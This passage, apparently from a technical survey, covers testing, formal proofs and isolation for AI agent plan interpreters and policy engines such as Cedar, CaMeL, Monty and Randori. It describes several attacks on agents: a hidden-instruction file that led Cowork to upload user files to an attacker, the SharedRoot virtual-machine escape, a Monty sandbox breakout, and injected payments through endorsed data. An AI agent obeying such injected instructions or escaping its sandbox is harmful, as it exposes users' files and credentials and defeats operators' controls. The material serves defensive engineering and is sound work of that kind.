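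The 21 bugs also varied widely in importance. Two only caused the formatter to drop comments from a policy. Another sometimes caused the brackets around a negated expression to go missing when a policy was printed, which could change what the policy forbids.

### Generating inputs that matter

If a generator chooses a policy, the data and a request independently, the policy will usually refer to users or attributes that don't exist, so most tests will exercise only the error-handling code. Disselkoen and colleagues instead generate a schema first, then data that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that use that data.

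Well-typed policies have the opposite problem, since they never reach the error-handling code. The developers therefore added a generator whose conditions may contain type errors. They hoped coverage guidance would lead this second generator to well-typed conditions too, so that it could replace the first, but it didn't, so they use both.

Even then, many tests were trivial. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the type-directed generator were just the word `true` or `false`. A new generator that builds expressions of every type, including text and numbers, reduced this to 9.7% of the expressions with a true-or-false result. The old generator's tests could already run every line of the code, so line coverage had not revealed the problem.

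A test suite can run every line of `format` and still miss its bug. Suppose the toy interpreter has only two labels, public and secret. The template, the inserted value and pc (the combined label of the current conditions) can each have either label, which gives eight combinations. The faulty rule ignores only the value's label, so its result is wrong only when the template and pc are public and the value is secret. Tests that cover only the other seven combinations would not detect the bug.

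A tester could therefore track which combinations of operation and labels the tests have covered, instead of which lines of code. There are few enough labels to try every combination.

### The bugs that Cedar's tests missed

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their generated tests missed, with a cause for each. The causes fall into three groups:

| Why the tests missed the bug | Bugs |
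|---|---|
| The necessary input was too rare | Wrong results from the `in` operation; acceptance of an invalid decimal number; a validator that never finished on certain inputs |
| The generators did not systematically produce malformed input | A parser crash; acceptance of malformed policies; acceptance of schemas with unknown attributes |
| No test called the function | A crash when filling in a policy template; a failure to convert some policies to another format; wrong validation of policies made from templates |

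The error in `in` matters most for an agent. Cedar uses this operation to decide whether a user belongs to a group or a file is in a folder. If it wrongly returns false, a policy that forbids sending anything from the `finance` folder doesn't apply to a budget file in that folder. The operation is a core part of the engine and the differential tests targeted it, but they never generated an input that triggered the bug.

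Longer runs might have found the bugs that rare inputs trigger, though the developers consider one such input, which keeps the validator from finishing, extremely unlikely. They found that bug while writing a proof.

More computing time would not help with the other six. The generators build a policy as a structured object and then print it, so the text always has valid syntax. The random-byte test does produce invalid text, but it probably rarely resembles a policy closely enough to get far into the parser. The developers were investigating grammar-based mutation testing, which alters the rules for valid text and generates inputs from the altered rules. To cover the functions that no test called, someone has to list the engine's public functions and write a test for each.

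All nine known misses come from the inputs rather than the oracle, but the oracle may have missed bugs too. If both versions share a misunderstanding, it could go undetected by any method and so never appear on the list. The tests found 21 of the 30 known bugs, or 70%, but they may have caught a smaller share of all bugs because the list contains only known misses.

### Testing noninterference by running a program twice

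Cedar's tests check authorization decisions, but a plan interpreter also has to keep the right labels on data. Testers can check the labels by testing for noninterference, the property that hidden inputs cannot change visible outputs. They run the same program with two different secrets and compare what an outsider receives.

In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues applied this method to a small simulated computer in which every number has a label. They put bugs into its rules one at a time and measured how long random testing took to find each. One bug labelled the result of every addition as public regardless of the numbers' labels, which is much the same mistake as the one in `format`.

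Two starting states generated independently would almost never have the same public parts, so the researchers generated one state at random and made the second by changing only the secret parts of the first.

The way they generated programs made an enormous difference:

| How the generator writes programs | Tests per second | Average time to find the addition bug |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses every instruction with equal probability | 24,129 | 83 seconds |
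| Prefers instructions that keep more programs running | 11,466 | 5.3 seconds |
| Adds short sequences that make sense together | 8,541 | 0.56 seconds |
| Also prefers valid memory addresses | 7,915 | 0.03 seconds |
| Runs the program while writing it and avoids instructions that would crash | 3,284 | 0.0009 seconds |

The last generator ran about a seventh as many tests per second as the first but found the bug roughly 96,000 times faster. Most programs from the first generator crashed, after an average of 0.47 steps, while those from the last ran for 11.6 steps. A generator for agent plans should likewise keep track of which variables exist and what they contain, so that most of its plans run to the end.

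The researchers also varied when they compared the two runs. On a larger version of the computer, with jumps and procedure calls, they first compared only the memory at the end of each run and failed to find one bug in five minutes of testing. They then started from random intermediate states, ran a single instruction and compared nearly everything. This found each bug in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The method requires an exact definition of when two intermediate states count as equivalent, and a random state that could never occur in practice may cause a false alarm.

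A random failing program is hard to understand, so the testing tool, QuickCheck, looks for a shorter one that still fails. For one bug, it reduced programs of 20 to 40 instructions to four. In a noninterference test, the tool has to shorten both versions the same way, or they are no longer a valid pair.

These experiments are good evidence that random testing can quickly find lost labels, but the researchers knew which bugs they had inserted, and Python is far larger than their simulated computers. Tests can also contain bugs. The definition of equivalent states for the most advanced machine had a serious flaw, and an error in the generator kept the tests from revealing it. Hriţcu and colleagues found the flaw only when they later attempted a proof.

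### A test plan for a plan interpreter

These methods can be combined in one test program for an interpreter like CaMeL's. It needs simulated tools that return generated data, a stand-in for the reader model, and a recorder in place of the planner that saves every message the planner would have received. Each round of testing could work like this:

```
repeat:
    plan, data = generate()
    L     = choose an observer        # the outsider or the planner
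    data2 = copy of data, with everything hidden from L changed
    a, b  = run(plan, data), run(plan, data2)

    # 1. Values
    require a.values == standard_python(plan, data)

    # 2. Labels after every operation
    for each operation in a:
        require label(result) covers all labels of inputs, and pc

    # 3. Two runs
    if a and b both finish:
        require view(a, L) == view(b, L)

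    # 4. Exceptions
    a, b = the same runs, with one operation forced to fail
    if both fail at that operation:
        require planner_messages(a) == planner_messages(b)
```

In the second check, one label "covers" another if it is at least as restrictive. The fourth check must use the planner as the observer, so that the two runs differ only in text the planner is not allowed to read.

Suppose the generator writes the plan that inserts the budget into an email and chooses the outsider as the observer. The budget is 120 in the first run and 250 in the second, and the stand-in for the reader returns the outsider's address. The checks give these results:

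| Check | With the faulty `format` | With the correct `format` |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Passes, because the text is right | Passes |
| Labels | Fails at `format`, because a public result contains a secret value | Passes |
| Two runs | Fails, because the outsider receives 120 in one run and 250 in the other | Nothing to compare, because the policy engine stops both runs |
| Exceptions | Passes | Passes |

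If the stand-in returns a colleague's address, the email doesn't reveal the bug, because the colleague is allowed to see the budget in both runs. The label check still fails, because it doesn't depend on the recipient. It also identifies the faulty operation, so the developer can reduce the failing plan to two lines, one that fetches the budget and one that formats it.

The two-run check is still necessary because the label check depends on its own rule being correct. If the same developer wrote both the interpreter and the label check and forgot about pc in both, the label check passes despite the bug. The two-run check needs only a definition of what each observer may see, rather than a rule for each operation.

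That definition should include labels as well as values. In the earlier example, a plan changes `status` only inside a secret branch, so the variable is public in one run and secret in the other. If the test compares only values that are public in both runs, it skips `status` and misses the leak. Hriţcu and colleagues therefore treat a difference in labels as visible to the observer.

Some differences between runs are deliberate. If a policy lets the reader choose among four approved colleagues, changing the notes may change who receives the email. The tester can use the same choice in both runs, so that any remaining difference is a bug.

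#### Comparing values with Python

A plan interpreter for a restricted form of Python should compute the same values as standard Python for every program it accepts, so standard Python can be the second implementation in a differential test. This test finds bugs such as a conversion that returns the wrong number or a loop that runs one time too many. It can't detect when the interpreter drops a label, because standard Python has no labels.

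The generator must stay within the permitted part of the language, and the test should run standard Python in an isolated environment in case it doesn't. If the policy engine stops a plan early, the test compares the values up to that point. An interpreter that uses Python's strings and numbers will pass many of these tests because it runs the same code for them as standard Python. The tests are more useful for the parts that the interpreter's developers wrote themselves, such as loops, assignments and function calls.

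#### Forcing exceptions

Random plans fail in only a few ways, so the fourth check makes operations fail on purpose. The CaMeL error message that quoted a restaurant review would fail this check, because different reviews in the two runs produce different messages. A message that gives only the line number and error type passes.

The tester should also force errors inside the policy functions and the code that combines labels. If the engine is supposed to fail closed, each of these tests should end in a refusal. An engine like Cedar ignores a policy that raises an error, so the test has to run on the software around the engine, where a developer may have chosen to refuse the call.

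#### Replaying old flaws

Whenever a test finds a bug, developers should save a small version of the failing input and rerun it after every change. Disselkoen and colleagues save reduced sets of generated inputs in this way. Running these sets quickly exposed bugs in early versions of new features, including a new way of matching wildcards, so the developers could fix the bugs without waiting for the daily test run.

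The collection for a plan interpreter could start with published flaws in other systems, such as a list with two names, an error message that quotes a tool result, or a forged tool call at the end of a saved conversation. A regression test is better if it tries the same forbidden action through every operation that might perform it, because an exact copy of an old attack is often not enough. For example, the first repair of the special-method escape in smolagents blocked the reported route, but other operations could still run special methods.

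#### Hostile programs and the environment outside

A generator that writes only permitted plans never produces an escape attempt. The tester also needs a second generator for programs that the interpreter should reject, just as Cedar's developers needed malformed policies. The oracle can be a list of the kinds of values a plan may hold, such as numbers, text, lists and approved tools. The test checks the result of every operation against this list. This catches an escape at its first forbidden step, before the program does any damage.

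If an escape succeeds anyway, its consequences depend on the environment around the interpreter. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 tests that imitate what hostile code might try on a Linux system. The tests try to read system information, explore and change files, contact outside servers, gain administrator rights or exhaust the machine's resources. They are designed for the environments where AI evaluators run code written by models.

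Running the suite on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems, largely confirmed that the platform was ready for untrusted code. It also showed that the code could read some environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys, and this led to a review of the settings.

One of the 51 tests makes a DNS query, which could have revealed the open channel in AgentCore's Sandbox mode. A test of ordinary web connections would have missed it. But the suite shows only whether an action succeeds. Some access, such as reading the time zone, is harmless or necessary, so the operator has to decide what the code should be able to reach. The tests also don't cover labels or policy decisions, so a plan interpreter that lost every label could still pass all of the tests.

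Finally, developers can check the test plan by putting the `format` bug back into the interpreter and measuring how long the tests take to find it. If the tests take hours to find a known bug, passing them is only weak evidence that the interpreter has no other bugs.

### What ten million passing tests show

Suppose an engine passes n independent random tests. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the largest value for which this chance is still at least 5%:

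```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n
```

After ten million passing tests, the bound is 3 divided by 10,000,000, or about one failure in 3.3 million tests.

This bound applies to the generator's inputs, and n should include only tests that could have revealed the bug. If 1% of ten million plans insert a secret into a public template, only 100,000 tests cover that case, and the bound rises to about one failure in 33,000. The formula also requires independent tests, so it doesn't strictly apply to coverage-guided fuzzers, which create new inputs by altering old ones.

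Even a valid bound on the failure rate is almost no help in predicting whether an attacker will succeed, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. Suppose a policy engine wrongly approves a call when one argument is a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings. Ten million random strings have roughly a 1 in 21,000 chance of including the right one, so the engine will almost certainly pass every test. The real failure rate is far below the bound, but an attacker who learns the string, perhaps by reading the engine's published code, can succeed every time.

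If the generated plans resemble those that planners write, the bound is an upper limit on how often honest users will encounter a fault. But to protect against an attacker, a developer needs tests that deliberately search for rare failures, or an argument that covers every input.

### Language models that search for bugs

In 2026, researchers reported that language models had carried out such a deliberate search in JavaScript engines, the interpreters and compilers that run programs in web pages. These engines resemble plan interpreters because both must run untrusted code safely, but JavaScript engines are much larger and don't track data labels.

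*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system of language-model agents that starts from known bugs. The agents work out why a bug occurred, look for other places in the code that might contain the same mistake, and write and run a program to test each one. In about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, three of which were duplicates. Four of the vulnerabilities earned $35,000 in bounties, and two received CVE numbers. Starting from the same V8 bugs, AFuzz found 19 more in the engines of Firefox and Safari, including one duplicate.

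One of the V8 bugs that AFuzz found repeated an earlier mistake, in which one of the engine's compilers stored a count in a field that was too small for it. The new bug was in a different compiler, where the code looked different and triggering the bug required a program in another language, so a fuzzer that altered the program that triggered the old bug would have been unlikely to find it.

The method is expensive, and the researchers' budget covered only about a quarter of the 3,146 past bugs they had collected. It also needs a record of past bugs, which a new plan interpreter doesn't have. Bugs from similar systems might work instead, since the method succeeded on other companies' engines. The incomplete fixes in smolagents look like good starting points.

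*State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (Wong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateLens, a system that gives the model a smaller role. The model uses the engine's code, comments and old bug reports to select which internal conditions to track. A conventional fuzzer then runs the tests. To address the weakness of line coverage, it keeps any input that produces a new combination of these conditions, even if the input runs no new code. StateLens found 68 new bugs in six engines and, in a 72-hour comparison, found 70% more bugs than the best existing fuzzer.

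The researchers also examined 35 known vulnerabilities in V8. In 31 of them, one part of the engine relied on a condition that another part had set up or had since made untrue. Plan interpreters have bugs of this kind too. For example, the policy engine relies on a label that `format` assigned earlier. Tests of each component alone can easily miss these bugs.

Neither experiment tested a policy engine. Crashes and failed internal checks can help a tester recognise a bug in a JavaScript engine, but a wrong authorisation decision looks the same as a correct one. A tester of policy engines might therefore want a language model to supply the correct decision for each test as well as the input.

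In *Reparo* (2026), language models wrote access-control policies for existing software, and the researchers compared the policies' decisions with independently generated expected answers. After automatic repairs, almost all the Cedar policies were valid, but their decisions matched the expected answers in only 82.0% to 86.5% of cases. For Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, the range was 76.3% to 80.2%. Agreement was lower for decisions that depended on more conditions.

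When a test's result differs from the expected answer, either the policy or the expected answer could be wrong. If a model supplied the expected answers for ten million tests of a policy engine and 1% were wrong, the developers would have 100,000 false alarms to investigate. It is safer to let a model propose unusual plans, policies and requests, and to judge the results using the engine's written rules, a second implementation or a two-run comparison.

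## Proofs, smaller languages and second barriers

Ten million random tests will almost certainly miss a policy engine's mistake about one particular eight-letter string. A proof can rule the mistake out because it covers every string. In a machine-checked proof, the argument is written in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Reviewers then don't have to check the steps, but they still have to make sure that the theorem states the property they need and applies to the software that actually runs.

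### What Cedar's proofs cover

Cedar's developers proved their theorems in Lean, about the simplified model that they also use for differential testing. One theorem concerns forbid policies:

```
for every request r, data d and set of policies P:
    if r and d satisfy some forbid policy in P
    then decide(r, d, P) = Deny
```

Disselkoen and colleagues list seven properties that they proved for the model:

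- It refuses any request that satisfies a forbid policy.
- It refuses any request that satisfies no permit policy.
- If it allows a request, the request satisfies some permit policy.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference to the decision.
- The policies that Cedar selects as relevant give the same decision as the full set.
- A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error.
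- Every function finishes.

All seven properties can hold while Cedar wrongly lets the budget go to the outsider, as in the earlier email example. When `recipient_cleared` was missing, the forbid policy raised an error, so the request didn't satisfy the policy and the theorem didn't require a refusal.

The proofs are more than three times as long as the model, and most of them concern the validator:

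| Component | Lines of Lean model | Lines of Lean proof | Lines of Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | Not counted separately |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |
| Evaluation and decisions | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The developers did not model the parser, which makes up about a quarter of the production code. Lean had no library for generating parsers, and it was unclear what they could usefully prove about a parser.

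Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. Lean accepts a recursive function only if there is evidence that it always finishes. While supplying that evidence, the developers found that their definition of the validator could run forever, which they say would have been difficult to find by testing. They found the other three bugs while trying to prove that policies the validator accepts never cause type errors. A false theorem has no proof, and the point where an attempt to prove it gets stuck often shows which case the code handles wrongly.

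The theorems are about the model, not the Rust code that applications run, and only testing links the two. If the Rust code mishandled one particular eight-letter string that the model handled correctly, every theorem would still be true and the tests would almost certainly pass.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to close this gap. The first was to write the production engine in Lean, whose compiler translates programs into C. But few programmers know Lean, debugging might mean working through the generated C code, and a compiler bug could create a security flaw because C doesn't prevent memory errors. The second was to prove theorems about the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

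Cedar also lets users prove properties of their own policies. A tool translates the policies into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one set of policies allows and another refuses. If no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent. A company that reorganises its policies can use this check to confirm that they still allow the same requests, but the check does not show that the original policies were right.

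### A theorem about the program that runs

Garby and colleagues chose the approach that Cedar's developers rejected. Their interpreter is a Lean program that calls the language model and runs the plans the model writes. Their noninterference theorem therefore applies to the program that runs, with no second version that might differ from it.

Proving the theorem doesn't require predicting what the model will write. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a similar approach. It compares a reference agent, which follows its plan exactly, with one that may also make calls outside the plan, and puts both under a monitor. Its definitions leave the model's behaviour unspecified, except for a few choices that matter for injection, which are parameters. A theorem that holds for every value of those parameters also covers a model that an attacker fully controls.

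Garby and colleagues' guarantee still depends on Lean running the program correctly and on the developer labeling every data source and putting a check in every sensitive tool, none of which the theorem covers. Their tests used simulated banking tools written in their own language, and they acknowledge that a real bank or mail service would be outside it.

Plans can also contain `endorse`, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. In 1,296 runs under attack, two attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed them. Banning `endorse` blocks this attack but makes some legitimate tasks impossible. When the researchers tested the ban on two models without attacks, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with the other.

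### Checking a plan before it runs

A proof about a plan interpreter needs a case for every feature of the plan language, so a smaller language makes the proof easier. Tallam and Miller propose, but have not built, a replacement for CaMeL's restricted Python that has only bounded loops, explicit conditions and simple function calls. Its type system would include the labels, so a checker could reject a plan with a forbidden flow before it runs.

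The earlier `status` example shows what checking in advance could achieve:

```
status = "within budget"
if budget > limit:
    status = "over budget"
send(to=outsider, body=status)
```

An interpreter can miss this leak when it skips the branch. A checker that examines the whole plan finds that `status` depends on the budget whether or not the branch runs, and rejects the plan. The rejection reveals nothing about the budget, because the checker never reads the figures. It also happens before the agent acts, so it can't leave a task half finished.

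However, the checker needs the labels before the plan opens any files. At that point, it can't determine whether `fetch("budget")` will return a file that four people may read or one that forty may read. It could apply the strictest label, which would block some legitimate plans, or leave that part of the check to the interpreter. Garby and colleagues expect the two kinds of check to complement each other.

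*SPA* (2026) describes a small language designed for such checks. Its plans are written in JSON, a plain data format, and consist of a few kinds of step, such as reading, extracting, branching and repeating. The language forbids arbitrary computation in conditions and forbids expressions in tool arguments, so a checker can follow the labels from step to step without running the plan.

The main objection to a new language is that models have seen far more Python. In one example from Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a factorial function that their interpreter could parse, even with a summary of the syntax in the prompt. SPA's format reduces this problem because it works with constrained decoding, which lets a model output only text that fits a given grammar, so the plan will be syntactically valid even if it is wrong.

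On complete tasks, the unfamiliar language seems to matter less than the policies do. Garby and colleagues ran their agent, Randori, and CaMeL on the same banking tasks without attacks:

| Model | Randori, with label checks | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The differences between the first two columns are well within the margin of error, so the new language could still moderately reduce the number of successful runs. Turning on CaMeL's policies reduced that number by 14 to 16, although its language stayed the same. Randori avoided most of that loss, partly because it can endorse data.

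Plans can also be written in an existing typed language. Garby and colleagues discuss TypeGuard, which checks plans written in Haskell, and TACIT, which uses Scala. Models can already write these languages, and their compilers have had years of use, but a large compiler then becomes part of the trusted computing base. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL with policies completed 7. This is further evidence that strict policies limit what these agents can do more than the choice of language does.

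A small language therefore looks like a good choice for routine office tasks, but it has a drawback that these comparisons don't measure. If the language can't add up a column of figures, someone has to write a tool that can. That tool also needs a correct labelling rule, so some of the code removed from the interpreter returns as tools.

### Python in a memory-safe interpreter

Developers can also keep Python and replace the software that runs it. Monty, from the software company Pydantic, interprets a subset of Python and is built to run code that language models write. Its developers wrote it in Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, for example by using an object after freeing its memory.

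Monty implements its own strings, lists and functions, whereas smolagents borrows those of the host program. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a program in Monty cannot open a file or a network connection because the interpreter contains no operation that does so. When a program calls a tool, Monty pauses and passes the request to the host, which decides whether to carry it out. This pause is a natural place for a policy engine. The tool runs with the host's full authority, so a tool that fetches any address it receives gives the program access to the network.

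In 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty and read a secret on its server. Someone succeeded in less than 48 hours. In *Hack Monty*, Hewitt (2026) explains that the attack combined two bugs. In sections of Rust code marked "unsafe", the programmer, rather than the compiler, must ensure that the code uses memory correctly. One of Monty's few unsafe sections relied on an object staying in memory. But the garbage collector, which frees objects that a program no longer uses, could miss that this object was still in use and free it. An attacker could then replace the object with their own data and run arbitrary code.

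The attack needed a specially written program, so an outsider who controls only values could not have carried it out. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw by making the collector keep every object that the unsafe code depends on. Hewitt writes that without the unsafe code, the collector's error would probably have caused only a crash or a wrong result.

Hewitt says Pydantic now has more confidence than ever in Monty, partly because the contest's almost 1.5 million requests led to only one escape. This is weak evidence, since many of those requests may have been similar. He also acknowledges that the collector's design still doesn't guarantee that it will find every object in use. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the package page for a later release, still calls the project experimental and "not ready for prime time".

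Memory safety does not ensure that labels are correct. For example, the Rust compiler would accept a `format` operation that drops the budget's label.

### Isolation outside the interpreter

If a plan escapes its interpreter, the operating system can still limit the damage. Each process has its own memory and needs the kernel to open any file or network connection, so an operator can run the interpreter in a process that is denied both. Monty's standard version runs programs in separate worker processes that start without the host's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. The host treats every message from a worker as untrusted. Because Monty reuses workers, a program that takes one over could spy on later sessions, up to 1,000 by default. Pydantic recommends using each worker only once if the users don't trust each other.

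Another form of isolation is WebAssembly, an instruction format for programs that can use only their own block of memory and the functions the host gives them. *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) calls running Monty this way a "sandbox-in-a-sandbox". A memory error in Monty should then stay inside Monty's block of memory. Pydantic warns that its WebAssembly version shares a process with the browser or server that runs it, so a crash of the JavaScript engine can still affect the host.

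A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host computer. An attacker who controls everything inside the virtual machine can reach the host only through a flaw in the hypervisor or something the operator has shared with the machine.

Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. Pydantic's *Monty* lists startup times of 0.8 milliseconds for a new Monty sandbox, 16 for a WebAssembly one, 195 for a local container and 1,500 for a remote sandboxing service. The comparison favours Monty because its workers were already running, while the others started from scratch. Even the container's delay would hardly matter for an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer.

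An operator can keep the policy engine and the credentials outside the barrier, but labels are harder to protect because the interpreter inside assigns them. After an escape, the policy engine can no longer rely on the labels, only on its own records, such as a record that it sent the budget into this virtual machine. It could treat everything that comes out as containing the budget, but this would block many harmless messages. Kairos is less restrictive because it compares outgoing values with incoming ones.

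Isolation also can't stop an agent from misusing a channel it is allowed to use. Tallam and Miller point out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send confidential data in a plausible message. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar case in Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved servers, including Anthropic's own. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The isolation worked as intended and allowed the upload because Anthropic's server was approved. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own access token.

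The barriers therefore cover different bugs. The column on proofs assumes a noninterference theorem about the interpreter that runs, with correct labels on all data sources:

| Bug | Proof | Small language, checked in advance | Memory-safe interpreter | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `format` drops a label, and an approved tool emails the budget to the outsider | Prevents it | Prevents it if the checker's rule is right | No effect | No effect |
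| A plan reaches the host program's functions through a string's attributes | Prevents it if the proof also covers access to the host | Prevents it if plans cannot read attributes | Prevents it only if the interpreter has its own objects | Contains it |
| The interpreter uses memory it has freed | Depends on the compiler | Leaves less code that could do this | Prevents it outside unsafe sections | Contains it |
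| A link leads a file tool out of its folder | No effect unless the proof covers the tool | No effect | No effect | Limits the tool to shared files if it runs inside |
| A forged tool call skips the policy engine | No effect unless the proof covers the agent runtime | No effect | No effect | No effect if the tool runs outside |
| Nobody wrote a policy for calendar invitations | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

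### SharedRoot and the shared file system

A virtual machine contains an escape only as well as its operator limits what it shares with the host computer. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI published a flaw in Cowork that it called SharedRoot. According to The Hacker News, the local version of Cowork for Mac gave its virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system. Inside the virtual machine, only the administrator account, root, could reach these files, and the agent ran as an ordinary user. But the virtual machine's Linux kernel had a known flaw, CVE-2026-46331, that let an ordinary user become root. The agent could then read and change any file available to the person logged in to the Mac, including files with passwords and keys.

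The hypervisor worked correctly. If Cowork had shared only the folder the user selected, an attacker with root access would have gained little beyond that folder. Because Cowork shared everything, the kernel inside the virtual machine was the only barrier, and an attacker who had taken over the agent could attack it directly.

The researchers triggered the escape with a short message of their own, and no permission request appeared. This proves that the escape worked, but it doesn't show how often an instruction hidden in a document would lead the agent to attempt it. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had used the vulnerable local version.

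Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a fix. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which protects users who keep that setting, but The Hacker News reports that those who run it locally are still exposed. According to an Anthropic help page, existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally.

In its May 2026 account of Cowork's first version, Anthropic had written that, apart from the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, "nothing else on the host is visible". That may have been true for the ordinary user account in the virtual machine, but in the version that Accomplish AI tested, other parts of the host were visible to root. A virtual machine is supposed to isolate the host even from root.

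Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, or at least making the rest read-only. It also suggests switching off kernel features that ordinary users don't need. Updating the kernel fixes this flaw, but the researchers expect others like it, so limiting what the machine shares is a more lasting fix. Anthropic concludes in its own account that well-tested components such as hypervisors had held up, while the software it built around them had failed. In SharedRoot, the kernel was one of those well-tested components, and its flaw became serious because of what Cowork shared.

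### When more layers mean more trusted code

Adding a layer helps if an attacker has to defeat it as well as the others. It hurts if the guarantee now needs that layer to work too. If each of n components has a flaw with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is:

```
attacker must defeat every component:    p^n
every component must work:               1 − (1 − p)^n
```

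If p is 5%, an attacker who must defeat two barriers gets past both in 0.25% of cases, while a defense that needs all six of its components to work fails in about 26%.

*AgentKernel* has features of both cases. Its design surrounds an agent with four layers, which check identities, filter incoming text, control the agent's memory and limit what tools can do. The paper argues that breaking one layer does not automatically break the rest. But the filter labels incoming text, and the system later uses those labels to decide which files and connections a tool may use. An attacker who gets a wrong label past the filter might therefore also get excessive permissions. The paper proposes testing for this attack.

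All four layers depend on the same large trusted computing base, which includes a central registry and the adapters between the agent and its resources. According to the paper's limitations section, the base also includes the language-model classifiers, which one list in the paper omits, and nobody has tried to make it as small as possible. The guarantee also fails if an agent can reach a tool without going through the adapters, for example with a password left over from an earlier setup.

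The paper leaves formal verification to future work and suggests first finding out which components are necessary. The classifier that reviews actions might be unnecessary if the deterministic checks can express enough rules, but the classifier that filters incoming text would remain. Cedar's developers could prove theorems about their engine because they could state exactly what it should decide, but nobody has an equally exact definition of which texts the filter should reject.
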